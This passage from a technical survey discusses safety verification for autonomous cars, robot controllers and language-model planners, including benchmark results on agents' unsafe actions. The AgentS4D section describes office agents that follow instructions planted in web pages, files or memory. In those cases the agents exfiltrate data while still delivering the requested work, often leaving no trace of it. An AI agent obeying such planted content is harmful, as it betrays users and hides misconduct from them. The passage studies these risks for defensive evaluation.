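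A car that can't reverse and has driven into a dead-end alley is not in this region, because it can stop and stay there. It will never reach its goal, but it satisfies "never collide".

LaValle knew of no practical way to determine accurately whether a state lies in the region. Showing that a state lies outside it can be much easier, because one collision-free trajectory that continues forever is enough. For a car, that trajectory might end in a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses periodic paths, such as a circle that stays clear of the terrain and that the aircraft can repeat indefinitely.

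### Plans that end where safety can continue

Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* uses this idea in a safety check for cars. Its *invariably safe set* contains the collision-free states from which a controller can keep the car collision-free at all later times. A trajectory passes the check only if it is collision-free and ends in this set.

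The exact set is hard to compute in traffic, so they use a smaller one. A car following another belongs to it if it could avoid a collision by braking, or by swerving into the next lane, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. When the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the car behind, the distance needed for braking is

v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ,

where v and a are the following car's speed and deceleration, w and b are those of the car ahead, and δ is the reaction time. In their experiments a was 4 m/s², b was 5 m/s² and δ was 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the distance is 9.0 m. If the car ahead is already stationary, it is 28.3 m. A swerve of one lane width, at the maximum sideways acceleration of 8 m/s², takes 1.24 seconds including the reaction time, during which the car covers 17.2 m. The car can therefore wait longer before swerving than before braking,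 as long as the next lane is free.

An ordinary motion planner proposes where the car should go, usually by assuming that other drivers do the most likely thing. The safety check then runs in every planning cycle:

1. It predicts every legal motion of the other road users and encloses the space they might occupy.
2. It finds the last moment at which the car, following the proposed trajectory, is still in the invariably safe set.
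3. From that moment, it plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, an emergency manoeuvre that misses all the predicted spaces and ends in the invariably safe set.
4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the proposed trajectory up to that moment, with the fail-safe trajectory attached. If it fails, the car continues with the combination approved in the previous cycle.

Pek and Althoff prove by induction that the car stays safe indefinitely. It starts from a standstill, which they treat as safe. In each later cycle, it either gets a new approved trajectory or keeps the old one, which remains valid because step 1 already covered everything other road users could legally do. Each check covers only the next few seconds, but the car always has a verified path to a state where it can remain safe.

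The short horizon also makes the check practical, because the space that other road users might occupy grows quickly with time. The framework in Pek, Koschi and Althoff's *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* stores the approved fail-safe trajectory in redundant memory, so the car still has a safe plan if the planning computer fails.

### What the driving experiments showed

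The induction doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. To test this on a real BMW, Pek and Althoff wrote a planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the car to about 10 m/s towards a foam dummy vehicle without reacting to it. The fail-safe trajectory took over after 7 seconds, and the car stopped in front of the dummy. In another test, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW remained safe in all 127 experiments. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) reports the same outcome with planners that deliberately ignored other traffic.

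A check that interferes constantly would be useless, however safe it was. Pek and Althoff therefore recorded a human driver on a 17 km commuter route near Munich and afterwards computed when their method would have intervened. On the drive with the most interventions, it could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations. They examined each one by hand:

| Reason for intervening | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
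| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | no |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | no |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. Better maps and traffic rules would probably remove many of these false alarms without weakening the proof.

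The guarantee holds only if other road users obey the traffic rules. If another driver breaks them, the BMW may still crash, and Pek and Althoff claim only that it will not be to blame.

### Is a stopped robot safe?

Many fail-safe trajectories end in a standstill, and researchers disagree about whether stopping is enough to ensure safety. In *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments*, Vaskov, Kousik and colleagues (2019) define a stationary robot as never at fault in a collision. They argue that no planner can promise to avoid every collision, because on a busy highway any nearby driver could cause one on purpose. They concede that a robot could meet their definition by never moving. A stricter definition could require the robot to leave others enough room to brake or swerve, but proving that it does so would depend on assumptions about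 how they react.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, accept a full stop as a safe state in town only if the car isn't merging into or crossing another lane. One of their simulations shows why. A container hides the traffic on a main road until the car is about 2 m from joining it. A car that considers only visible vehicles brakes too late to avoid a crash unless the other driver reacts in time. Their own method assumes that a vehicle may be hidden there, so the car slows early. If the road turns out to be clear, the car slows to about 2.4 m/s before merging.

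The choice of fail-safe manoeuvre also affects how often a plan passes. Braking to a stop from 9 m/s takes 2.25 seconds at 4 m/s², but 4.5 seconds at a more comfortable 2 m/s². With the gentler braking, the verifier has to predict twice as far ahead, so the other vehicles' possible positions cover more of the road and it rejects more plans.

Vaskov and colleagues' definition determines who caused a collision, but not whether one will happen. For a specification about unsafe states, Orzechowski and colleagues' rule seems better, because a car stopped on a railway crossing is in danger whoever is to blame. A designer can express the rule by adding "stationary on a crossing" to the unsafe set. If a car is already on the crossing, its fail-safe trajectory then has to take it off.

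### Reaching the goal and staying there

A system can also reach its goal without being able to remain there. Suppose a car that brakes at up to 4 m/s² enters a 2 m long parking bay at 5 m/s, and there is a wall 1 m beyond the bay. If we treat the car as a point, it has 3 m in which to stop but needs 3.125 m, so it hits the wall. The trajectory still satisfies the reach-avoid property ¬u U g, because the car was in the goal before it hit the wall. To stay in the bay, it would have to enter at 4 m/s or less.

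The stronger requirement, reach-avoid-stay, can be written as G ¬u ∧ F G g, which means that the system is never unsafe and, from some moment on, is always in the goal. Checking this requires a run that continues after the plan ends, because on a finite trajectory F G g is true whenever the last state is in the goal, even if the car is passing through it at full speed.

*Reach-Avoid-Stabilize Using Admissible Control Sets* (Gong, Li and Herbert, 2025) also requires the system to settle at a chosen point after reaching its target. If the system can't rest there, it must settle into the smallest set around that point in which a controller can hold it.

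The method starts with separate Hamilton-Jacobi value functions for reaching the target and for avoiding the obstacle. A third function, similar to a Lyapunov function, measures progress towards the chosen point. Each function determines which controls are admissible, meaning they keep its requirement achievable. For reaching the target, every control is admissible while the value is negative, because there is time to spare. At zero, only controls that don't raise the value are admissible, and above zero, no control is.

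The method then simulates a trajectory from every point of a grid of starting states:

1. Until the deadline for reaching the target, it picks random controls that are admissible for both reaching and avoiding.
2. After the deadline, it picks controls that are admissible for both settling and avoiding.
3. If no control meets both requirements at some step, it rejects the starting state.
4. If the trajectory enters a region around the chosen point that the third function shows to be free of obstacles and possible to stay in, it accepts the starting state.

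Step 4 extends a finite simulation to unlimited time, much as the invariably safe set does for cars. The method doesn't look ahead, so a trajectory can use up its spare time and then be blocked by the obstacle. It therefore rejects some starting states from which better controls would have succeeded.

| System | Task | Starting states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass on a line | One target | 160,801 | 39 s |
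| Point mass on a line | Two targets | 160,801 | 149 s |
| Point mass on a line, with disturbance | Two targets | 160,801 | 153 s |
| Car at constant speed, with disturbance | Two targets | 257,091 | 190 s |

In the one-target task, the accepted states were almost the same as those that satisfy plain reach-avoid, because the region in step 4 nearly filled the target. This isn't true of every target, as the parking bay shows.

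Gong and colleagues prove that every accepted starting state meets the full requirement, but the proof seems incomplete when there are disturbances. It considers one simulated trajectory per starting state, under the worst disturbance according to the value functions. A different disturbance might lead to a state where no control is admissible.

### Requirements that start late

Some specifications exclude the first part of a trajectory by design. In the CartPole benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within 0.001 of zero from 8 to 10 seconds. The specification sets no requirements for the first 8 seconds, during which the controller produces 400 of its 500 outputs.

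This is reasonable when the system needs time to settle and the states on the way are harmless. The cart may start up to 0.1 m from the middle of its rail, so a requirement of 0.001 from the beginning would fail at once. Similarly, the single-pendulum benchmark starts at angles from 1.0 to 1.175 but requires an angle between 0 and 1 only from 0.5 seconds onwards.

But a requirement that applies only late in the run can miss an earlier violation. The rail in the model's description extends 0.5 m to each side, but the CartPole specification doesn't include the rail's ends. A simulated cart could travel to 0.6 m at 3 seconds, return and still meet the specification, although a real cart would have run off the rail. The designer can prevent this by also requiring the cart to stay within 0.5 m of the middle from 0 to 10 seconds. The extra check should take little computation, because a tool that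 works forwards in time has to enclose the earlier states anyway. The navigation benchmark already combines a late requirement to reach the goal with a requirement to avoid the obstacle throughout.

### Reasons to tolerate a violation

A strict "never unsafe" rule can forbid behaviour most people would want, such as a robot driving straight out of a closed area it started in. A driver may also have to break a rule to avoid something worse. For the BMW that swerved onto the shoulder, obeying a rule against driving there could have meant a crash.

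Designers often leave a margin by making the unsafe set larger than the set of harmful states. Two aircraft that come within five nautical miles of each other have lost their required separation, but they haven't collided. A car that is too close to the one ahead can drop back.

Avoiding every state that may lead to an inevitable collision can also stop a robot from doing its job. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, point out that a crowd may create so many of these states that the robot has to stop and wait too often. They instead estimate the probability of a collision and let the robot proceed if that probability is acceptably low.

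### Putting a time limit on a violation

Penalties and expected-cost budgets also tolerate violations, but they don't limit how long one lasts. A timed formula does:

G(u → F_[0,τ] ¬u)

Whenever the robot is in the unsafe set, it must leave within τ seconds. If each move on the example graph takes one second, the direct route s0, u, g satisfies this requirement for τ = 1. The formula is still a safety property in the technical sense because it has a time limit. If a simulation ends while the robot is in u, the verifier may have to extend the simulation by up to τ seconds to reach a verdict.

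The formula has a loophole. A robot that leaves u for a moment and goes straight back in satisfies it, however often this happens. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, close the loophole by requiring the recovery to last. They use signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits to the operators and applies them to continuous signals. For the closed area, their formula is

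u U_[0,α] G_[0,β) ¬u

Recoverability requires the robot to leave u within α seconds, and durability requires it to then stay out for β seconds. Each trajectory gets two scores, the margins by which it meets these limits.

Suppose a robot must leave an unsafe region within α = 3 seconds and then stay out for at least β = 10 seconds. A robot that leaves after 4 seconds and stays out for 12 scores (−1, 2), and one that leaves after 2 seconds and stays out for 11 scores (1, 1). Neither robot has the better score on both limits. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) argues for preferring (1, 1), because only that robot meets both limits.

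This formula covers one recovery. To cover every violation, the designer can require it to hold whenever the robot is in u: G(u → (u U_[0,α] G_[0,β) ¬u)). With the same limits, the robot can spend at most 3 of every 13 seconds in u over the long run, or about 23% of the time.

### Harm that recovery does not undo

All these formulas count the violation as over once the robot has left u. If the robot has injured someone in the closed area, leaving within 3 seconds doesn't undo the injury. A designer can add a fact to the state that becomes true when an injury occurs and stays true, then require that it never become true. This works only if the model represents injuries, and many models represent only positions.

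The risk from short visits accumulates. Suppose the robot faces a constant hazard of 0.01 per second while in the closed area. The probability of harm during a 5-second visit is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. Over twenty such visits it is 63%, although each one meets a 5-second limit. Requiring 10 seconds outside after each visit spreads the visits out but doesn't limit their number. A designer who wants to limit the total risk has to limit the total time in u, for example to 5 seconds over the robot's whole period of operation.

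A specification is therefore safer if it divides the unsafe set in two. The inner part contains the states where harm occurs or can no longer be prevented, and the specification never allows these. The outer part is the margin around them, where the specification can reasonably allow a violation if it sets a time limit and requires recovery. For the aircraft, the inner part contains a collision and every state that makes one inevitable, and the outer part is the rest of the five-mile zone.

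## How are plans written by language models and other generative models checked?

A classical planner searches a model of the task, so its plan reaches the goal even if the route goes through the closed area. A language model writes a plan one word at a time from patterns it learned in training, without such a search. The plan may include a step whose preconditions aren't met or fail to reach the goal, and asking again may produce a different plan.

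People use generative models as planners because these models accept ordinary instructions and sometimes handle large problems better than classical planners do. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 and two classical planners 48 block-stacking problems, with five minutes for each. GPT-5.2 solved all 48, and the better classical planner solved 22.

Shrinah and Eder's goal-constrained check ignores unsafe sequences that never reach the goal, because a sound planner would discard them. A language model may return such a sequence, so the check's guarantee doesn't carry over unless, before the robot moves, a validator rejects every plan that misses the goal. This doesn't work for an agent that picks one action at a time, because it acts before anyone knows whether it will reach the goal.

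*BeSafe-Bench* (2026) tests agents on websites, on phones and in simulated robots. GPT-5 completed about 25% of the web tasks. In 60% of the web tasks, it both failed and triggered a safety risk.

### Grading the final state or the whole run

Many benchmarks grade an agent only on the outcome, for example by inspecting the final code or database record. This can miss unsafe steps along the way. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that has to put an apple on a plate, which turns out to be stained. If the robot puts the apple down first and wipes the stains afterwards, the final state looks fine, although the apple has been on a dirty plate.

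*IS-Bench* contains 161 household tasks in a physics simulator, with 388 safety risks. Each safety condition has a trigger, which is the action that makes it relevant. A pre-caution must hold just before that action, and a post-caution must be met at some point after it:

```
pre-caution:   G(next action is "put apple on plate" → plate is clean)
post-caution:  G(stove is turned on → F stove is off)
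```

About a quarter of the conditions are pre-cautions. A final-state check would find most missed post-cautions, because a stove that nobody turned off is still on at the end. But it can't find a missed pre-caution if a later action removes the evidence.

Lu and colleagues tested the models with three kinds of prompt. The first contained a general reminder to consider hazards, the second an instruction to identify the risks before planning, and the third a list of the safety conditions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks completed, followed by the percentage completed safely.

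| Model | General reminder | Identify risks first | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3 / 33.8 | 53.8 / 33.8 | 76.3 / 67.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8 / 42.5 | 75.0 / 52.5 | 66.3 / 58.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 / 38.8 | 56.3 / 33.8 | 83.8 / 66.3 |

With the general reminder, GPT-4o met 82% of the post-cautions that its actions triggered but only 17% of the pre-cautions. When the prompt listed the conditions, it met 94% of the pre-cautions. The model could usually deal with a hazard it knew about, so its main difficulty was noticing the hazard.

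Models newer than these 2025 ones have the same problem. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same benchmark in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*. Without special safety prompting, GPT-5.2 completed 78% of the tasks but only 28% safely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 88% but only 26% safely. Prompts that made the models reason about safety at each step raised the share of tasks completed safely to about 45% for both.

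The two studies may have used different prompts, so small differences between their scores mean little. But GPT-4o's safe share was nearly the same in both, at 34% and 35%. The newer models seem to have improved at finishing tasks but not at finishing them safely.

The benchmark's own conditions also need checking. GPT-4o wrote them in English and as PDDL conditions such as "the stove is not on". People then ran a reference plan for every task to confirm that a robot could meet all the task's conditions. This shows that the conditions are achievable, but not that the list of hazards is complete.

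### Hazards that must be cleared before the task ends

Sima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of risk. A situational risk is a state that is dangerous only when combined with the next action, such as a dusty plate when the robot is about to put food on it. A temporal risk is a lasting unsafe state that the robot must clear before the task ends, such as a running tap. The robot doesn't have to clear it at once, and sometimes shouldn't, as when it needs the water to fill a cup.

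To handle both kinds, Sima and colleagues add a memory to the language model:

1. A second model keeps a graph of the objects and their states. After each action it updates only the part of the graph around the objects involved, so a tap that is out of view stays recorded as running.
2. Before each action, a program compares the graph and the intended action with a list of safety rules.
3. If a rule matches, the program adds advice to the planner's prompt about how and when to clear the hazard.
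4. After the task, the program checks the recorded states against the rules, and the agent uses the results to revise the advice.

With this memory, GPT-4o completed 66% of tasks safely, up from 35%. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, completed 49% safely, up from 18%, and met 89% of post-cautions, up from 46%. Neither model completed fewer tasks overall.

At first, the advice about timing made the robot clear hazards immediately, for example by turning off the tap before the cup was full, and task completion fell from 63% to 60%. After 60 practice tasks, completion had recovered to 64%, and the safe share had risen from 20% to 42%.

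"Before the task ends" is a weak deadline, because a robot can leave an empty pan on a lit stove throughout the task and still meet it by turning the stove off as its last action. A time limit of the kind described in the previous section would be better for hazards like this. A plan that turns the stove off last is also dangerous to interrupt, because the stove may stay on.

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a final-state check would miss. Its benchmark has 243 household tasks with about 12 potential hazards each. A program checks for hazards before every action and after the last one. The results below come from the most cautious setup, in which the prompt included safety guidelines and examples of safe plans, and the model then revised its own plan.

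Averaged over the models, 67% of the unsafe runs had hazards only during execution, 19% had them only in the final state, and 14% had both. Checking only the final state would therefore have missed about two thirds of the unsafe runs. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as most of its unsafe runs left hazards in the final state. It also had the best overall score, completing 78% of tasks safely. With the plain prompt, it had completed 93% of the tasks but only 36% safely.

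A model's plans need to be checked even if the model can tell which actions are safe. Qwen3-32B correctly classified 93% of single actions as safe or unsafe, but at most 51% of its plans were free of hazards. The models tested also had an easier task than a real robot would, because they received a complete written description of the scene, including which food had expired.

### When the world doesn't wait

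In both household benchmarks, nothing changes unless the agent changes it. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated city that keeps moving while the model computes. Each model steered a delivery robot along 36 routes at three levels of traffic. The robots reached their destination in 94.4% of runs, but they got there without a collision, a hazard such as an oil patch, or a traffic violation in only 0.7% of runs.

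Xu and colleagues repeated the runs in the heaviest traffic with the city paused whenever the model was thinking:

| | City paused | City moving |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Runs that reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per run | 3.3 | 40.7 |

About 84% of the collisions in the moving city happened while the model was deciding what to do. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from its default to the highest setting they tested, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. A plan can therefore be safe in the state the model observed but unsafe by the time the robot carries it out.

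The collision count can include one long contact several times, and many of the collisions were probably pedestrians walking into a stationary robot, which isn't at fault under Vaskov and colleagues' definition. But collisions while the robot was moving also nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4 per run, and four out of five runs were unsafe even in the paused city.

Some hazards also went uncounted, because the simulator checks for oil, water and trip hazards only after each move and can miss a patch that the robot crossed on the way.

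### Software agents that finish the job

The same gap appears when the agent works with files and web pages instead of plates and stoves. Suppose a user asks an agent for a manual. The agent writes a good one, but while writing it, follows an instruction hidden in a web page and sends a confidential file to an outside address. Someone who reads only the manual won't find out that the file was sent.

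In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) built 328 cases of this kind from 76 office tasks. Each case contains one planted piece of harmful content, which reaches the agent through one of six channels, such as an uploaded file, a web page or the agent's stored memory. They paired each of five language models with each of four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions. They ran every case once with each of the 20 combinations, 6,560 runs in total.

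Before the runs, the researchers specified what would count as unsafe in each case. Afterwards, one program checked whether the agent had delivered what the user asked for, and another looked for the unsafe behaviour in the agent's messages, tool calls, files and network records. An attempt at a forbidden action counted as unsafe, even if it caused no harm.

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6,560 |
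| Unsafe | 4,461 |
| Unsafe, but completed the task | 4,344 |
| Unsafe, with no evidence of it in the delivered result | 818 |
| Unsafe, with no evidence in the result, and completed the task | 810 |

In the benchmark, 97% of the unsafe runs completed the task. The reported totals imply that about 86% of the other runs did, although some of those broke down before anyone could judge their safety. Completing the task in this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a run was safe.

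The last two rows show that in 810 runs, or 18% of the unsafe ones, the user would have received the requested work with no trace of the problem in it, so even a careful reading would have missed it. In the other unsafe runs, the result contained some evidence of the problem, so checking it for more than completeness could have caught many of them. These two figures are less certain than the others because a program assigned the evidence to stages of the run, and Zhou and colleagues did not have people validate its labels.

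Every case contained an attack, so the overall unsafe rate of 68% doesn't describe ordinary office work. Among completed runs, the unsafe share ranged from 50% for the best combination of model and harness to 93% for the worst.

A record of the whole run is only enough if the grader can apply the rules reliably. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a language model judge with a grader that also used fixed rules. The judge was given every message and tool call, along with the grader's source code, but it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations the grader found. When it was also given the server logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. A few lines of ordinary code can check a rule such as "never call this tool with that address" more reliably than a language model can.

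*DynSTEER* (2026) notes that most existing trajectory graders compare a run with one reference solution, and that this penalises agents for finding other valid routes. On the example graph, a grader whose reference was the direct route would mark down the safe detour.

### Training a model against a plan validator

These benchmarks only sample behaviour, so a good score doesn't guarantee anything about the plan a robot is about to execute. If the task has a formal model, a program can check that particular plan.

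Fan and colleagues also use such a program in training. They wrote safety rules as PDDL3 constraints for four kinds of problem: stacking blocks, carrying cars on a ferry, moving objects between rooms with a gripper, and collecting spanners to tighten nuts. They then trained language models in two stages:

1. A classical planner solved the training problems. The validator VAL checked each plan, and the language model learned to imitate the plans that passed.
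2. The language model wrote eight plans of its own for each problem. VAL checked them, and training made the plans with higher rewards more likely.

The reward is 1 for a plan that is valid and safe, and −1 for one that VAL can't read. A plan that breaks a safety rule scores between −0.9 and −0.6, and scores higher the later the violation occurs. If the reference plan has ten steps, a violation at step 3 scores −0.81 and one at step 8 scores −0.66. Plans with other errors score at least −0.6, so a safety violation never scores better than a failed precondition or a missed goal.

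Before training, the two models in the table solved at most 2% of the problems in any domain. The table gives the results after both stages, as percentages of 50 new problems per domain.

| Domain | Qwen3-14B: solved safely | Qwen3-14B: broke a safety rule | Llama-8B: solved safely | Llama-8B: broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 88 | 0 | 78 | 2 |
| Ferry | 96 | 0 | 88 | 4 |
| Grippers | 98 | 2 | 82 | 2 |
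| Spanners | 100 | 0 | 94 | 0 |

The violation rates understate how often plans are unsafe. Fan and colleagues classify each failed plan by the first error VAL reports, so a plan that fails a precondition at step 2 does not count as a safety violation, even if it would have violated a safety constraint at step 5. The samples are also small, and zero violations in 50 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% at 95% confidence.

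The models had also trained on all four domains, so the test shows that they can solve new problems in those domains, but not that they can handle new kinds of rules. When Fan and colleagues described the same problems in English instead of PDDL, Qwen3-14B's average success fell from 95.5% to 84%, and its violations rose from 0.5% to 4%.

Training makes a safe plan more likely, but only checking the finished plan can rule out an unsafe one. Fan and colleagues therefore also combined the trained model with SafePilot, a program that checks each plan and requests a new one if it finds an error. The success rate rose to 97.5%, with an average of 1.16 attempts per problem. The untrained model reached only 25% with SafePilot. Combining the two seems right, because training reduces the number of attempts and the checker keeps faulty plans from reaching the robot.

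### What an ordering rule excludes

One of the block-stacking rules is a good test of what such a check covers:

```
(sometime-before (on-table b2) (on-table b1))
```

The rule requires block b1 to have been on the table at some point before block b2 is. Suppose b2 sits on b1, b1 sits on b3, and a fourth block, b4, stands beside them. The goal is to have all four blocks on the table. The shortest plan takes two moves, putting b2 on the table and then b1. The rule forbids this plan because b2 reaches the table while b1 is still on b3. To reach the same arrangement without breaking the rule, the robot has to put b2 on b4, then b1 on the table, and then b2 on the table.

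Fan and colleagues tested an ordering rule of this kind on a small robot arm. A sequence that ignored the rule made the blocks collide, while the trained model's plan finished without a collision. The unsafe sequence had the same error as one from a classical planner that had not received the rule, so the test shows that stating the rule helps, not that language models have an advantage.

The rule can also be weaker than its author intended. Suppose the real danger is having b2 on the table while b1 is anywhere else. A robot could put b1 on the table, lift it onto b4, and then put b2 down. This satisfies the sometime-before rule but creates exactly the dangerous arrangement. To exclude it, the designer needs a different constraint:

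```
(always (not (and (on-table b2) (not (on-table b1)))))
```

VAL would correctly accept the bad plan under the first rule and reject it under the second. A validator cannot determine which rule the designer should have written, and a model trained against the wrong rule will learn to satisfy it.

### Verifying a small controller instead of the planner

Robots also use generative models that produce motion directly. A diffusion model, for example, starts with random noise and gradually refines it into a trajectory. Such planners can have millions of parameters, but the tools that compute reachable sets for neural networks work only for controllers with a few hundred neurons.

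Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, avoid the problem by not verifying the planner. They take one trajectory from the planner, treat it as fixed, and use a second, much smaller network to steer the robot along it. In most of their experiments, this network has two hidden layers of eight neurons each. Its input is the difference between the robot's current state and the next few points of the trajectory.

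The verifier then computes sets that contain every state this closed loop can reach from any starting state in a given box, under any disturbance up to a given size. The trajectory passes if none of these sets overlaps an obstacle and the last one lies inside the goal.

To keep some of the planner's variety, Nath and colleagues repeat this for many trajectories and store the ones that pass in a library. When the robot has to move, the planner proposes a new trajectory, and the robot follows the stored one closest to it. With a large enough library, the difference between the two trajectories becomes small. If 5% of the planner's proposals are close enough to the one it has just made, and all of those would pass verification, sampling 60 trajectories gives a 95% chance that the library contains a good match. This result assumes no disturbances.

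Tests of the method used a wheeled robot and simulated quadcopters, with four types of planner, including a vision-language model that draws a route from a photograph and an instruction. The table shows how often the planners' own trajectories from the chosen starting states were safe.

| Planner | Robot | Followed without correction | Followed by the small network | Verified trajectories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
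| Diffusion | Quadcopter, 6 state variables | 78.5% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Flow matching, a related method | Quadcopter, 6 state variables | 68.5% | 81.5% | 100% |
| Vision-language model | Wheeled robot | not reported | 16% | 100% |

The 100% comes from discarding every trajectory that fails the proof, not from better planners. It is still a far stronger result than testing could give. In one example, a million simulated flights included only seven collisions, so a tester who ran a thousand would almost certainly have seen none. The method would have rejected that trajectory without any simulations, because the enclosure overlapped the obstacle.

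Verification took one to two minutes for the wheeled robot, about two minutes for the quadcopter with six state variables, and 36 minutes for a quadcopter with 12, so the robot has to rely on trajectories verified in advance. If the obstacles move, a program can compare their new positions with the stored enclosures in about 0.12 seconds.

The proof depends on the equations of motion, the assumed limit on disturbances and the list of obstacles, and it covers only the moments at which the verifier computes an enclosure. It covers only the parts of an instruction that someone has turned into regions to enter or avoid. In one test on a real robot, the vision-language model planned a route that was supposed to pass over a food item and avoid everything else. If the model had mistaken another object for the food, and the designer had used its answer to mark the obstacles, the verifier could have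 certified a route over the wrong object.

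## What can a verdict of safe miss?

A verdict of "safe" covers only the moments the verifier checked, in the model it used, for the unsafe states somebody listed. A robot can do harm outside any of these even if the proof is correct.

### Between two checks

Suppose a robot drives at up to 10 m/s and a program checks its position every 0.2 seconds, so the robot can travel 2 m between checks. If an obstacle extends from 0.5 to 1.5 m, the robot can be at 0 m at one check and at 2 m at the next. Both checks pass, although the robot has driven through the obstacle.

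Checking more often helps only against thick obstacles. Even with a check every 0.02 seconds, the robot moves 0.2 m between checks, so they can miss a chain or a glass door.

A better solution uses the robot's speed limit. Any moment between two checks is at most 0.1 seconds from the nearer one, so the robot is never more than 1 m from a checked position. If a fixed obstacle is more than 1 m away at every check, the robot can't touch it in between. If the obstacle moves, its top speed counts too, so a cyclist at 5 m/s raises the required clearance to 1.5 m.

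This rule also rejects harmless motions, such as driving alongside a wall 0.8 m away. Motion planners therefore often use continuous collision checking, which looks more closely only where necessary:

1. Measure the clearance at both ends of a stretch of motion.
2. If the two clearances add up to more than the robot can travel in that time, accept the stretch. To hit the obstacle, the robot would have to cover at least the first clearance on the way there and the second on the way to the end point.
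3. Otherwise, check the position halfway through and repeat the test on each half.

Beside the wall, the clearances add up to 1.6 m, less than the 2 m the robot travels, so the program splits the stretch. The robot travels only 1 m in each half, so both halves pass. With the obstacle at 0.5 to 1.5 m, the clearances add up to 1 m, so the program splits the stretch again and finds the robot inside the obstacle at the halfway point. If the robot only just touches an obstacle, the splitting would never end, so the program stops at some minimum length and reports a collision.

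The travel limit has to hold for every part of the robot. The tip of a 1.5 m arm turning at 2 radians per second moves at 3 m/s, while its base stays still.

A planner can also compute the swept volume, which is all the space the robot's body occupies during the motion, and test it against the obstacles once. For a robot 1 m wide driving straight ahead, this is a strip 1 m wide. But a swept volume doesn't include when the robot occupies each part of the space. Two cars that cross a junction a minute apart sweep the same space, so with moving obstacles the planner has to compute swept volumes for short periods or accept false alarms.

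### Checking a controller at every moment

These methods check one known motion. A controller produces a different motion from each starting state, so a verifier has to cover the moments between checks for all of those motions together.

*Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the risk with a sketch of a trajectory that is inside its safety corridor at every discrete time point but briefly leaves it in between. An earlier method for verifying decision-tree controllers worked only in discrete time, so it would miss such an exit. The 2023 paper presented the first algorithm to verify these controllers directly in continuous time.

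A decision-tree controller picks an action by applying a series of tests to the state, such as whether x is at most 3. Engineers like such trees because people can read them. The trees are awkward to verify because two almost identical states on either side of a threshold can get completely different actions, whereas a neural network usually gives similar states similar actions. In each control period, the algorithm passes the set of possible states down the tree. If a test has the same result for every state in the set, the whole set follows that branch. Otherwise, the algorithm splits the set at the threshold and sends each part down its own branch. It then uses a Taylor model to enclose each part's motion over the whole period, as some tools for neural network controllers do.

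In the worst case, the number of sets multiplies every period, so a tree with four leaves could produce 4³⁰ sets, more than a quintillion, after 30 periods. In practice, a set usually follows a single branch. The amount of computation depends mainly on how often a set straddles a threshold, so a large tree can be easier to verify than a small one.

The main test was a quadrotor with six state variables that had to follow a corridor for 30 control periods. Its tree had 177 nodes and imitated a neural network. The algorithm proved that the quadrotor stays in the corridor at every moment and reaches the goal. The paper gives the running time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Even the longer time is shorter than any one of the 16 pieces of an earlier verification of the neural network, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. However, the new proof covers only the tree, so an engineer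 who still uses the network can't rely on it.

For a cart that balances a pole, Schilling and colleagues also removed the time limit. Eventually, all the states at the start of a control period lay within sets that the algorithm had already explored. No new states could follow, which proved that the cart balances the pole forever. They could not verify a harder version in which the pole starts hanging down.

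### One pendulum, two verdicts

Even a verifier that covers every moment can analyse a different controller from the one installed. In the single-pendulum benchmark from Sasaki and colleagues' competition report, for example, the pendulum must be within 1 radian of upright from 0.5 seconds onwards. The benchmark specifies that the network controlling the pendulum reads its state every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between.

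CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified this system. But the controller fails under immrax's assumption that the network updates its output continuously. A simulation from the starting state with the largest angle and outward speed is still outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

A simpler system shows how a controller can do worse when it reacts faster. Suppose a robot starts 1 m from a target, sets its speed in metres per second equal to its remaining distance in metres, and must be within 0.6 m of the target after 0.5 seconds. The table gives its distance at that time.

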